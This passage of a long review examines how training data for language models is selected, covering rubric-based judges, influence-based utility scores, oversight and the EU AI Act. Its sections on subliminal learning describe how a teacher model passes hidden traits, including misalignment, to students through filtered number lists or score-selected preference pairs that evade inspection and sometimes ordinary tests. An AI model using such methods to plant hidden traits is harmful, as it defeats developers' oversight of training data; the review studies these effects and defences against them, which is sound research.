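Generating more rubrics did not help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Across seven judges on the full benchmark, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with the judges' own. These gaps would probably be smaller on everyday questions, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

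Even good rubrics don't remove every error. In one case, a judge correctly noted that an answer failed a required check but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

### Which checks decide the verdict

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked at individual checks. They wrote security reports about invented cloud systems and planted errors in some of them, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every check in the rubric. Hand-written and model-written rubrics both rejected every flawed report, but the hand-written rubrics passed about 96% of the correct reports and the model-written rubrics about 4%. Switching between three Claude models as the judge changed these figures by only a few percentage points.

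The model-written checks often required things the task did not, such as advice on how to fix a problem. Even checks that look reasonable can together reject many correct reports if a report has to pass them all. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct reports will pass.

To find the checks responsible, Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. For rubrics of this kind it reduces to a simple rule, which is to divide each failure equally among the checks that the report failed. They give an example with four checks:

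| Report | Failed checks | Credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | A | A gets 1 credit |
| Flawed | A, B | A and B get 1/2 credit each |
| Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D get 1/3 credit each |
| Correct | D | D gets 1 blame |

Only A catches the first flawed report, so deleting A would let it through. Deleting D would let the correct report pass without letting any flawed report through, because B and C still catch the third flawed report. Deleting B or C alone would change no verdict. But if developers deleted both, only D would catch the third report, so they have to recalculate the effect of each deletion after every change.

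Simply asking a model to improve a rubric made the rubric worse. One hand-written rubric passed 97% of correct reports, but after Claude Opus revised it four times, it passed only 6% in one run and 11% in another. Across all the revision experiments on these reports, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had ever failed a correct one. But showing a model 36 reports marked "pass" or "fail" let it repair a bad rubric, raising the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to more than 80%.

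The ordinary accuracy score can hide all this. The bad rubric passed 6% of correct reports and caught 99% of flawed ones, so its accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which nine out of ten reports are flawed. It would also provide a poor training signal if a policy had to pass every check to earn a reward, because nearly all the policy's answers would get the same score. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) addresses the same problem in rubrics for following instructions, and describes an earlier system, DR Tulu, that keeps revising its rubrics during training so that they give the policy's answers different scores.

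### Testing a rubric by changing the answer

The best way to learn what a rubric teaches is to train a policy with it, but that is expensive. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, propose a cheaper substitute. They have a model edit an answer until it should pass every check in a generated rubric, then see whether it also does better on an expert's rubric. They also edit answers to fail every check. The two scores are

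transfer of improvement = expert checks gained / expert checks failed before the edit

transfer of damage = expert checks lost / expert checks passed before the edit

where gains and losses are net. For example, suppose an answer passes six of ten expert checks. If it passes seven after the improving edit, the first score is 1/4, or 25%. If it passes two after the damaging edit, the second score is 4/6, or 67%.

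They tried this on 105 questions from HealthBench, a set of health questions with expert rubrics, using answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Answers changed to fail a generated rubric lost 55% to 70% of the expert checks they had passed. Changing answers to pass a generated rubric hardly helped. They gained 11% of the expert checks they had failed when the rubric was by Claude Opus 5, and showed no clear gain when it was by either of two other models. All three models' rubrics had scored moderately well on older tests, which compare the wording of the checks or the scores that two rubrics give to existing answers. Those tests did not show this difference.

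On this evidence, a generated rubric is better at detecting that answers have got worse than at helping a strong model improve. Part of the difference may come from the edits, since an answer that fails every check on one list is likely to be bad by almost any standard. The expert rubrics are also an imperfect reference, since they scored physicians' answers above deliberately bad ones only about 60% of the time.

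Direct training gives a result more favourable to generated rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses several methods to generate rubrics for 2,000 user requests and trains three policies of about 3 to 7 billion parameters on each set. Every set of rubrics improved the policies on two general benchmarks. Policies this small may have had gaps that even a crude list of requirements could help fix. GPT-5.6 Terra probably met most of the obvious requirements already, and the ones it still missed were those that the experts included but the generated rubrics mostly left out.

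## How reliable is a measured utility score?

Utility scores used to choose training data are estimates of how much each example will help, and they are wrong if training on the highest-scoring examples doesn't help.

### When the top scores collapse

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, report a clear failure of this kind. They wanted to pick the 1,000 examples from a pool of 10,000 that would most improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K's test questions. Half the pool was school math word problems from GSM8K, and half was general instructions with answers. They scored each example with LESS, a popular 2024 method that compares gradients. An example scores high if a training step on it would move the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as a step on the target questions.

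In all three repetitions, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples were arithmetic problems rather than general instructions, and most were 30 to 66 tokens long. The table shows the percentage of test questions the trained models answered correctly.

| Selection | First | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 19.6 | 23.7 | 35.6 | 26.3 |
| Random, with the same lengths as the highest scorers | 35.6 | 43.4 | 18.0 | 32.3 |
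| Random | 52.9 | 28.2 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| Highest scores within quotas | 66.1 | 45.3 | 54.4 | 55.3 |

A person choosing examples for an arithmetic test might well have made the same mistake of picking only arithmetic. The averages exaggerate the harm, because most of the gap between the highest-scoring examples and randomly chosen ones comes from the first repetition. The result is better evidence that choosing the highest-scoring examples didn't help than that it generally does harm. All these models scored below the published results for the original Qwen model, partly because the test required an exact answer within 256 tokens. Some of the differences may therefore come from how the models presented their answers.

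The last row shows how Su and colleagues fixed the problem. They divided each source into four equal groups by length and took the 125 highest-scoring examples from each group, for a total of 500 per source. This method beat random selection in every repetition, by 13 to 19 points.

Part of a measured gain could be luck, because results also vary with the random seed used in training. Retraining models on four fixed selections with different seeds gave results up to 8.9 points apart for the same 1,000 examples, with a standard deviation of 4.25 points. The average gain of 16 points over random selection is nearly four times that standard deviation.

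The quotas that repair the selection are constraints a person can read and check by counting. But the quotas alone can't explain the gain over random selection, since a random draw from this pool is already about half arithmetic and has a natural spread of lengths. Most of the gain must come from the scores, which seem to work well for comparing one short arithmetic problem with another but poorly for comparing an arithmetic problem with a general instruction.

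Accuracy also depended on the quotas. In a check on 200 questions, accuracy was 65.5% with the full rule, but fell to 40% when the share of arithmetic was raised to 70%. With quotas for length alone, it was 10%, because every selected example was still an arithmetic problem.

### Influence that does not help

Utility scores can also be misleading when compared across targets. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, used LESS to choose training examples for seven benchmarks at once. The candidates were mostly about mathematics, coding and logic, yet their average influence was highest on MMLU's exam questions. LESS therefore picked more examples for MMLU than for any other benchmark. When LESS selected a tenth of the data or more, models trained on its selections did slightly worse on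 MMLU than models trained on random examples.

Dai and colleagues call this spurious influence, meaning that something unrelated to helpfulness raises the score. One likely cause is the length of the target answers, which are shortest for MMLU. Across six of the seven benchmarks, shorter answers went with higher influence (correlation −0.77). LESS averages each gradient over the tokens in an answer, and this average tends to shrink as answers get longer. LESS corrects for gradient size, but the pattern remained. The pattern was much weaker among individual questions, so length is only part of the explanation.

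Their alternative, BIDS, first puts the scores for each target question on a common scale:

normalised influence = (influence − average for that question) / standard deviation for that question

Suppose three candidates have these scores, where higher means more helpful.

| Candidate | Influence on an exam question | Influence on a coding problem | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | +1 and −1 |
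| B | 8 | 0.2 | 0 and 0 |
| C | 6 | 0.3 | −1 and +1 |

A developer who takes the two candidates with the highest raw scores gets A and B, and neglects the coding problem. BIDS adds candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one whose score on any single target question is furthest above the average of those already chosen. If it starts with A, it adds C next, because C exceeds A by 2 on the coding problem and B exceeds A by only 1.

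With a tenth of the data, models trained on BIDS's choices averaged 46.0 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 44.9 for random selection and 44.4 for LESS. With 15% of the data, BIDS beat random selection by only 0.4 points, entirely because of an instruction-following benchmark, and was slightly worse on average over the other six. Balancing the scores fixed the failure of LESS, but selecting data by influence still wasn't much better than selecting it at random here.

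A simpler fix is to take the best remaining example for each target question in turn. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared this with taking the examples that scored highest for any question. Taking the highest-scoring examples did consistently worse than the other methods on three of five tasks.

### Choosing worked solutions

Developers also fine-tune models on long worked solutions to teach them to reason, and often choose solutions with hard problems or long explanations. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) chose them with influence functions instead. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LIMO, a small curated set of solutions, and noted which test answers changed from wrong to right and which from right to wrong. They then removed the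 10% of solutions that contributed least to the corrections and most to the new errors, and repeated the training.

Selecting training data by influence raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.2% to 81.1%, while removing a random tenth of the data raised it to 78.4%. On two sets of competition problems, random removal produced most of the improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the evidence that selecting by influence helps is weak. No selection method was consistently best for a Qwen model trained on the data chosen with Llama.

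Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, ran a larger comparison, in which each method picked 10,000 of 93,000 mathematical solutions.

| Selection | Average over eight benchmarks | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.0 | 60 |
| LESS | 57.0 | 71 |
| Longest solutions | 58.7 | 142 |
| DeGMatch | 60.7 | 87 |

LESS beat random selection but lost to picking the longest solutions, a rule anyone can apply by counting words. However, the longest solutions contained twice as much text as LESS's choices, and for programming problems, picking the longest did worse than random selection.

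Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of LESS to similarities among the gradients of long solutions. Fifty directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation among these gradients, and the directions were similar whichever test was the target. LESS therefore ranked the solutions in much the same order for every target. DeGMatch keeps only solutions to problems that resemble the target, then subtracts the average gradient and removes the dominant directions before comparing gradients. In a smaller experiment, these two changes to the gradients contributed about one point of DeGMatch's five-point gain over random selection.

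### Aiming at the test

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, measures the effect of the target set by explicitly selecting web text for particular benchmarks. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), ranks a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to each benchmark example. A document's score depends on its best rank for any example, and a small classifier learns to predict which documents score highly, to filter the rest of the web text. BETR measures a document's resemblance to benchmark examples rather than its effect on a model, so it isn't a utility criterion in the narrow sense, but it depends on a target set in the same way.

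The researchers used one target set of ten standard benchmarks, called Core, and another of 39 different benchmarks, called Noncore. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on both sets.

| Selection | Core | Noncore |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |

Compared with the DCLM classifier, targeting Core raised the Core average by 1.7 points but lowered the Noncore average by 2.1. A developer who tested only on Core would have thought the data was better in general.

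This is overfitting to the measure, because the selection favoured the kinds of knowledge and skill that Core tests. Core was too narrow to stand for general ability, even though it covers general knowledge, common sense and language. The overfitting did not come from the models having seen the answers. The researchers targeted separate example questions and removed overlaps with the Core test questions from the web text. In a smaller experiment, targeting the test questions themselves made almost no difference.

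Narrower targets had larger side effects. Targeting HellaSwag alone gave the best HellaSwag score of any single target, 61.5%, but only 28.7% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. Using more targets helped with unfamiliar tasks. Going from one Noncore benchmark to five barely raised the Core average, but adding more after that raised it steadily.

### From small models to large ones

Developers often compute scores with a small model and use them to train a large one, as Engstrom and colleagues did with DsDm. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this practice by training models of several sizes on ten datasets. The models with 57 million parameters used 175 times less computation than those with 760 million, but datasets that gave the small models a low loss generally gave the large ones a low loss too. This could hold even on tasks where the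 small models did no better than guessing. Models that used 370 times less computation than the large ones matched them poorly on two of the six test collections.

Selecting individual texts was more demanding. DsDm scores from smaller models always helped the 760-million-parameter model more than random selection did. But the benefit began to shrink when the smaller model used only a quarter of the larger one's computation, a far smaller gap than 175 times.

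Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a weaker match between small and large models. They compared 23 datasets and tuned the training of each large model to its dataset, as developers do. When the small models used the usual settings, their rankings of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with those from the large models. A slight increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reversed the order of two versions of the DCLM dataset.

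A single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the change in test loss is roughly

change = −η × a + (η²/2) × b

where a measures how well the dataset's gradient lines up with the test's, and b measures how sharply the test loss curves along the step. Lower is better, and the numbers here are invented.

| Dataset | a | b | Change at η = 0.01 | Change at η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
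| First | 2 | 10 | −0.0195 | −0.20 |
| Second | 1.5 | 4 | −0.0148 | −0.22 |

The first dataset ranks higher when the learning rate is low, and the second when it is high. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The small models then learn less, but their dataset rankings correlated above 0.92 with those of the tuned large models.

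The two studies are compatible. Khaddaj and colleagues compared very different datasets, such as Wikipedia and general web text, while some of Wang and colleagues' datasets differed only in how strictly a filter removed repetition. Small models are probably reliable for comparing very different datasets, but their results need more careful interpretation when the differences are subtle. Neither study tested models with more than a billion parameters, and the models that companies deploy are much larger.

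The best cut-off may change with the amount of training compute, even when the ranking still holds. In the Apple experiments, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ training operations to 30% at 10²³.

Scores can also go out of date within a single training run. Su and colleagues combined new gradients for the target with candidate gradients from 40 training steps earlier. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.95 or higher with fully updated scores, but its top tenth missed 10% to 22% of the examples that the updated scores would have selected.

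### Checking a score

The most direct way to check a utility score is to retrain the model on random subsets of the data and compare the results with the score's predictions, as Ilyas and colleagues did for datamodels. On a large collection of photographs, Khaddaj and colleagues found a rank correlation between predicted and actual losses of only 0.21 when the scores came from the large model itself, and 0.19 when they came from models up to 1,000 times smaller. The correlations are low partly because of randomness in training, which no score can predict.

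Retraining experiments should measure success on the task as well as the loss. Nayak and colleagues found that LESS reliably identified examples that lowered the loss on target questions. But in one comparison, examples chosen by ordinary text similarity gave better results on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

Repeating runs with different seeds shows whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Given the standard deviation Su and colleagues measured, the difference between two single runs on the same data has a standard deviation of about 6 points. Averaging three runs for each selection reduces this to 3.5 points. In their setting, a five-point lead based on one run per selection would therefore be little evidence of a real difference.

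Held-out targets should include different kinds of tasks, not just new questions of the same kind. Su and colleagues also tested their models on a second collection of word problems, which is a useful check on arithmetic but couldn't reveal a loss of general knowledge.

A random baseline takes little effort and is often hard to beat. Nayak and colleagues found that random examples matched or outperformed many popular methods, especially when the selection was large. In some cases even the best method did not improve on the model before fine-tuning, so the comparison should include that model too. The random selection should also contain as much text as the chosen one. Lee and colleagues gave each method 10,000 solutions, but DeGMatch's contained 45% more tokens than the random ones. A fairer baseline would keep drawing random solutions until the token totals were equal.

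## What oversight loses when utility scores decide

A utility score can pass all of these checks and still leave people with less control than a written standard would. Oversight includes at least five abilities: to set the standard in advance, check a sample of verdicts, let affected people contest a verdict, notice when the target itself is wrong, and say who is responsible.

### One dropped page

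Suppose a housing charity's web page explains how tenants can challenge an eviction, and a developer drops it from a training set. If the judge used a written scale, it gave the page a low score. If the judge used a utility criterion, it estimated that training on the page would do too little to lower the loss on the target set.

With a written standard, the developer could have decided in advance to keep pages that explain the law to the public. A developer who selects by utility chooses a target set instead, and can't tell from it what will happen to legal advice. MONA depends on being able to judge in advance, because its overseer approves an action before anyone knows the result. Quotas like those of Su and colleagues can restore some of this ability, for example by reserving part of the training set for legal advice.

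People can check a written scale by reading and scoring a hundred pages themselves, which is how Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that a language model's ratings were too high. They can't confirm a utility score by reading the charity's page. The developer could train one model with the page and one without it, but the random variation that Su and colleagues found between training runs would hide the effect of one page among millions. Developers can still check the scores in bulk by retraining on random subsets of the data, which tests whether the scores are right on average but reveals almost nothing about this page.

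If the judge uses a written scale, the charity can object by pointing to the line that was misapplied. Under a utility criterion, it would have to show that the estimate was wrong or argue that the target set should include tenants' questions. The first takes the developer's data and a lot of computation. Anyone can do the second if the developer publishes the target set. But even a successful objection might not last, because adding a similar page to the training set could make this one redundant. In practice the charity loses less than this suggests, because developers rarely tell publishers which pages they dropped, whatever the criterion, and a model can learn about evictions from other pages.

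The target may also be wrong. If it consists of trivia and school exams, dropping the page may be correct by the utility criterion, and testing the scores against that target will confirm the decision. To find the problem, someone has to compare the selection with a purpose the target set leaves out. Reading the discarded text can still help by revealing, for example, that a DataRater marks down every language except English. It helps less when the selections look as strange as DsDm's, because one more strange rejection doesn't stand out. Tests on other kinds of tasks can also expose a bad target, but only if someone thinks of the missing task.

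Responsibility is also harder to assign with utility scores. If a judge using a written scale rejects a page of advice for tenants, either the scale rates the page low, and whoever wrote the scale or chose the cut-off can answer for it, or the scale rates it high and the judge made a mistake. A utility verdict depends on the target set, the estimation method, the model that produced the scores and the cut-off. Nobody decided to drop advice for tenants, and finding out which choice led to it could take many training runs. The developer is still responsible for using the score and can record who chose the target set and why, since a person can reasonably defend a choice of a few target tasks.

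### Data that look harmless

The comparison so far has assumed that people who read training data know roughly what a model will learn from it. A reason to doubt this is subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another through data that shows readers no sign of the trait.

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the design and repeats part of it. Researchers give a model a trait by fine-tuning it or by adding an instruction such as "You love owls" to its system prompt, the standing text that comes before a conversation. This model, the teacher, then does unrelated work, such as continuing a list of numbers, writing code or reasoning through problems. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait.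 A second model, the student, trains on the rest, while a control student trains on output from a model without the trait. The researchers then ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

The original traits were preferences for particular animals and a tendency towards harmful behaviour, called misalignment. Students picked up these traits even though the filters were fairly strict. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the number lists, a format filter removed 23% to 38% of the teachers' output.

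Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for animals and extended it to actors and politicians. In one of the largest changes, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could hardly tell number lists by a teacher with a trait from lists by a neutral model (ROC-AUC 53%).

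The effect does not always appear. Teachers that wrote chess moves generally passed on their preferences less strongly than those that wrote numbers, and students based on Ministral showed almost no effect. With Qwen, students chose three of the ten animals less often after training on data from teachers that preferred them. Single-digit numbers also carried more of a preference than three-digit ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

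### Why the base model matters

The effect is most reliable when the student and the teacher start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever that output is about.

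An invented model with two parameters, a and b, shows how training on numbers alone can pass on a liking for owls. The model's answer to a number question is 2a + b, its liking for owls is b, and both parameters start at 0. The teacher is a copy with b raised to 1, so its number answer is also 1. The student is a copy with both parameters still at 0, and it trains only to match the teacher's number answer. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on that answer, so a rises to 0.4 and b to 0.2. The student's answer is now 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, which matches the teacher's. Its liking for owls has risen to 0.2, a fifth of the teacher's, although its training included nothing about owls.

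Suppose a second student has a different base model, in which the number answer is 2a − b. Learning to answer 1 moves a to 0.4 and b to −0.2, so this student's preference for owls falls. The same data have opposite effects on the two students, and nobody could predict either effect by reading the number 1.

The theorem covers only one very small step. It doesn't guarantee that a real student will show the trait after thousands of larger steps, so the failures that van der Weijden and colleagues observed are consistent with it.

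### An artifact of one training method?

Researchers disagree about how the trait reaches real students. An early explanation was that some words and numbers are linked inside a model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives the example that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Later work found transfer without such linked numbers and traced it to the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer.

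Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) try to explain in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* how the student acquires the trait from these data. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations, the values it computes while processing text, in a particular direction. The student learns a similar shift. When the researchers undid the shift in trained students, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. Almost nothing transferred when they removed the shift from the teacher before it wrote any numbers.

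This account also predicts some of the failures. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the shift directly to a Qwen model didn't make it favour the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred. Different base models represent concepts in different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is difficult.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on one way of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights W alone and trains two small tables of numbers, B and A, whose product it adds to them:

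new weights = W + (α/r) × BA

Here α controls the size of the change, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

Nief and colleagues varied the rank and the system prompt. The table shows how often Qwen students mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The original model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

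| LoRA rank | Same system prompt as in training (%) | No system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 10.7 |

The effect was strongest at a middle rank, mostly vanished when the system prompt changed, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The best rank depended on the animal (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), so the earlier experiments at rank 8 missed some preferences that can transfer.

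Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. The two groups therefore agree on much of the evidence, but one treats the low-rank condition as part of the mechanism and the other treats it as a sign that the effect is a fragile quirk.

"LoRA artifact" is probably too narrow a description of the effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only the table that converts tokens into numbers. This method isn't LoRA, but it strengthened the effect and produced it in models that had shown none under the usual method. Perhaps the effect depends mainly on limiting the ways training can change the model. Nief and colleagues also couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues had found strong and consistent effects, because OpenAI doesn't publish its method.

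The dispute affects how much the charity and the developer should worry. LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services, so a trait that spreads only through LoRA could still reach many models. But pretraining normally adjusts all of a model's parameters, and the web pages come from many sources. So these experiments give little reason to think that an ordinary web page transmits hidden traits during pretraining.

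### Hidden effects of selection

Another 2026 result is more relevant to automated judges because it required no new data. Hu and colleagues started with an ordinary preference dataset of marked answer pairs, and they report that a subset chosen by a model's scores can pass a hidden trait on to a student model.

This is a less visible form of the Bookshelf robot's problem. A reviewer could approve every pair in such a subset and still miss what the subset teaches, because the effect comes from which pairs it includes. In Bookshelf, a person could at least count the movements and backgrounds and see the imbalance. The shared-base condition may also offer less protection here, since Vo and colleagues note that data in ordinary language can carry a trait between models with different architectures.

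The result shows that selecting data by score can change a model's character even when none of the selected examples looks suspicious. It doesn't show that ordinary utility selection gives models hidden traits, because these scores were higher for data that agreed with a chosen trait, and a developer selecting for mathematics would have a different aim.

### Testing the model instead

People who favour utility criteria can reply that legible filters let all of this through. The number lists contained only numbers, and the preference pairs came from an ordinary dataset. A person checking each item against a written standard would have correctly approved it. Oversight loses less than it seems to by giving up that inspection, because the inspection never provided the assurance people thought it did. Rewriting the data isn't a dependable remedy either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in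 Large Language Models* (2026) finds that paraphrased data still passed on traits in many configurations.

Researchers detected the traits by testing the trained students against controls, which is also a form of oversight. Such a test can use a legible criterion. For example, anyone can state in advance that "the student should not name one politician far more often than the control does" and check this by reading the answers. The criterion applies to the model's behaviour instead of its training data.

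Such tests can also catch effects nobody was looking for. Van der Weijden and colleagues found two that no one could have learned about from the number lists. When they sorted the students' answers, they saw that training on the animal data had cut Qwen's share of valid answers from about 99% to about 50%. Qwen also refused 20% to 25% of questions about favourite politicians before fine-tuning, but fewer after training on data from teachers that favoured a politician.

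This reply is strong because a good test of a model is better evidence of what it has learned than a reading of its data. A developer who selects data by utility and tests the model thoroughly has stronger oversight than one who reads pages carefully but never tests the model.

### What the tests miss

Egan and colleagues point out that existing ways to prevent subliminal learning require knowing which trait to look for, and they propose a method that doesn't. They have one teacher model produce several datasets for different tasks, train a separate copy of the base model on each, and compare how the parameters change. A trait should change every copy's parameters by a similar amount, while a skill such as coding should change some copies much more than others.

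Suppose three datasets move the parameters by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 8 and 5 in the direction of a skill. The skill has a larger average than the trait (5 versus 1), but also a larger variance (6 versus 0.02). Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill, so the trait stands out. The researchers then exaggerate that direction and see what the model talks about. In their experiments with animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

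The method always finds some direction, whether or not there is a trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several datasets from the same teacher, which a developer filtering the web doesn't have. (Hu and colleagues try to describe the hidden effect in words instead.)

A test for one trait can miss a larger change in a related trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher model that preferred emerald could raise a student model's preference for green more than for emerald. A developer who tested only for emerald might conclude that little had changed. They compared 30 possible answers in each of 900 cases. In 75% of the cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait did. With 29 other answers, this could happen fairly often by chance, but in 56% of the cases the answer that gained more was closely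 related to the teacher's trait.

Traits can also stay hidden under some conditions. Vo and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the teacher generated. They trained the next copy on that student's numbers and continued for ten generations. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, while the students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, so an ordinary test would have missed the trait. But their activations were still shifted in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every test question.

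These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. A preference that never appears in a model's answers may also be harmless. The danger is that a developer's tests may not cover the conditions under which people use the model, because companies often write their own system prompts.

Other harms don't show up in the model's behaviour. If a training set includes someone's medical records without permission, that is wrong even if the model never repeats them. Reading the data can reveal the records, but testing the model may not. In the charity's case, a test can detect poor advice about evictions, but only if the developer thinks to include tenants' questions. Even then, the test won't show whether dropping the page caused the poor advice.

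### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets data-quality rules for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant and representative enough, with as few errors and gaps as possible "in view of the intended purpose". Developers must also examine the data for biases, identify gaps, and state what they assume the data measure and represent.

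These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

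A utility score could help a developer meet Article 10, but it probably wouldn't be enough on its own. The phrase "in view of the intended purpose" suits a utility criterion well because a target set can represent that purpose, so a developer could reasonably use the score as evidence that the data are relevant. The article's requirements also apply to whole datasets, or combinations of them, so a developer doesn't have to give a reason for each example.

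The other terms are harder to meet. A selection can lower the average loss while leaving out most of the data about a small group, which would make it less representative. Text with errors can also have high utility, as the shuffled web pages did for larger models. A score also doesn't describe the developer's assumptions, so a person has to. It is uncertain how strictly regulators will read these terms. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the official technical standards for the Act, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

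The rules on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, are more relevant to the charity's page. Annex XI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires developers to document what they designed the model to optimise for, why they made their main design choices, and how they filtered and selected the data. The European Commission's *Annex 12* requires them to describe their curation methods to companies that build on the model. A developer could use utility scores and still comply by naming the target tasks and explaining how it estimated each page's effect on them. People would then keep some ability to question the target and to say who chose it.

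It would not help the charity much. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a way to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. But the summary covers content the developer used, which does not include the charity's page.

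## Can a utility criterion be put into words?

A developer can document the target tasks and the estimation method without explaining which pages the score favours. The housing charity might learn that its page helped little with exam questions, but not whether the low score came from the page's subject, its legal vocabulary or its layout. The third option introduced at the start, selecting by utility but requiring a description that people can test, is meant to provide this explanation.

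Some researchers start with written criteria and measure how useful each one is, while others start with something a model learns from data and look for words that describe it.

### Measuring what written criteria are worth

In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) began with 25 scores for every document in a large public text collection. Eleven come from models that rate a named quality. These include FineWeb-Edu's educational scale, QuRating's four qualities, and new five-point scales for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. Another eleven are simple statistics, such as the share of words that contain no letters. The last three measure resemblance to books, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

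To rank the documents, the researchers had to decide how much each score should count. As with the two answers about getting to a campus, different weights can produce different winners. Meta-rater finds the weights by experiment:

1. Draw a random weight for each of the 25 scores.
2. Add up each document's weighted scores and keep the documents with the highest totals.
3. Train a small model on those documents and record its loss on held-out text.
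4. Repeat this with new random weights. The researchers found 256 small models a good compromise between cost and results.
5. Fit a function that predicts the loss from the weights.
6. Use the function to predict the loss for many more sets of weights, and average the best ones.

The researchers then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over eight tasks.

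| Selection | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 43.8 |
| Predicted influence | 43.8 |
| All 25 scores, equal weights | 44.7 |
| Random, with twice as much text | 45.7 |
| QuRating's educational value alone | 46.2 |
| The 11 named qualities, learned weights | 46.6 |
| All 25 scores, learned weights | 47.0 |

The learned weights beat equal weights by more than two points. The advantage over random selection also held for larger models, at 1.7 points with 3.3 billion parameters and 3.1 points with 7.2 billion. Training the small models took less than 1% of the computation needed to train one 1.3-billion-parameter model, but rating the documents took 1.4 times the computation needed to train that model.

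The 11 named qualities, which are criteria that people can read, provided 87% of the gain, and educational value alone provided about three quarters of it. Selecting by predicted influence, a utility criterion in the narrow sense, gained almost nothing here. This result comes from one version of one influence method, so it is weak evidence against the others.

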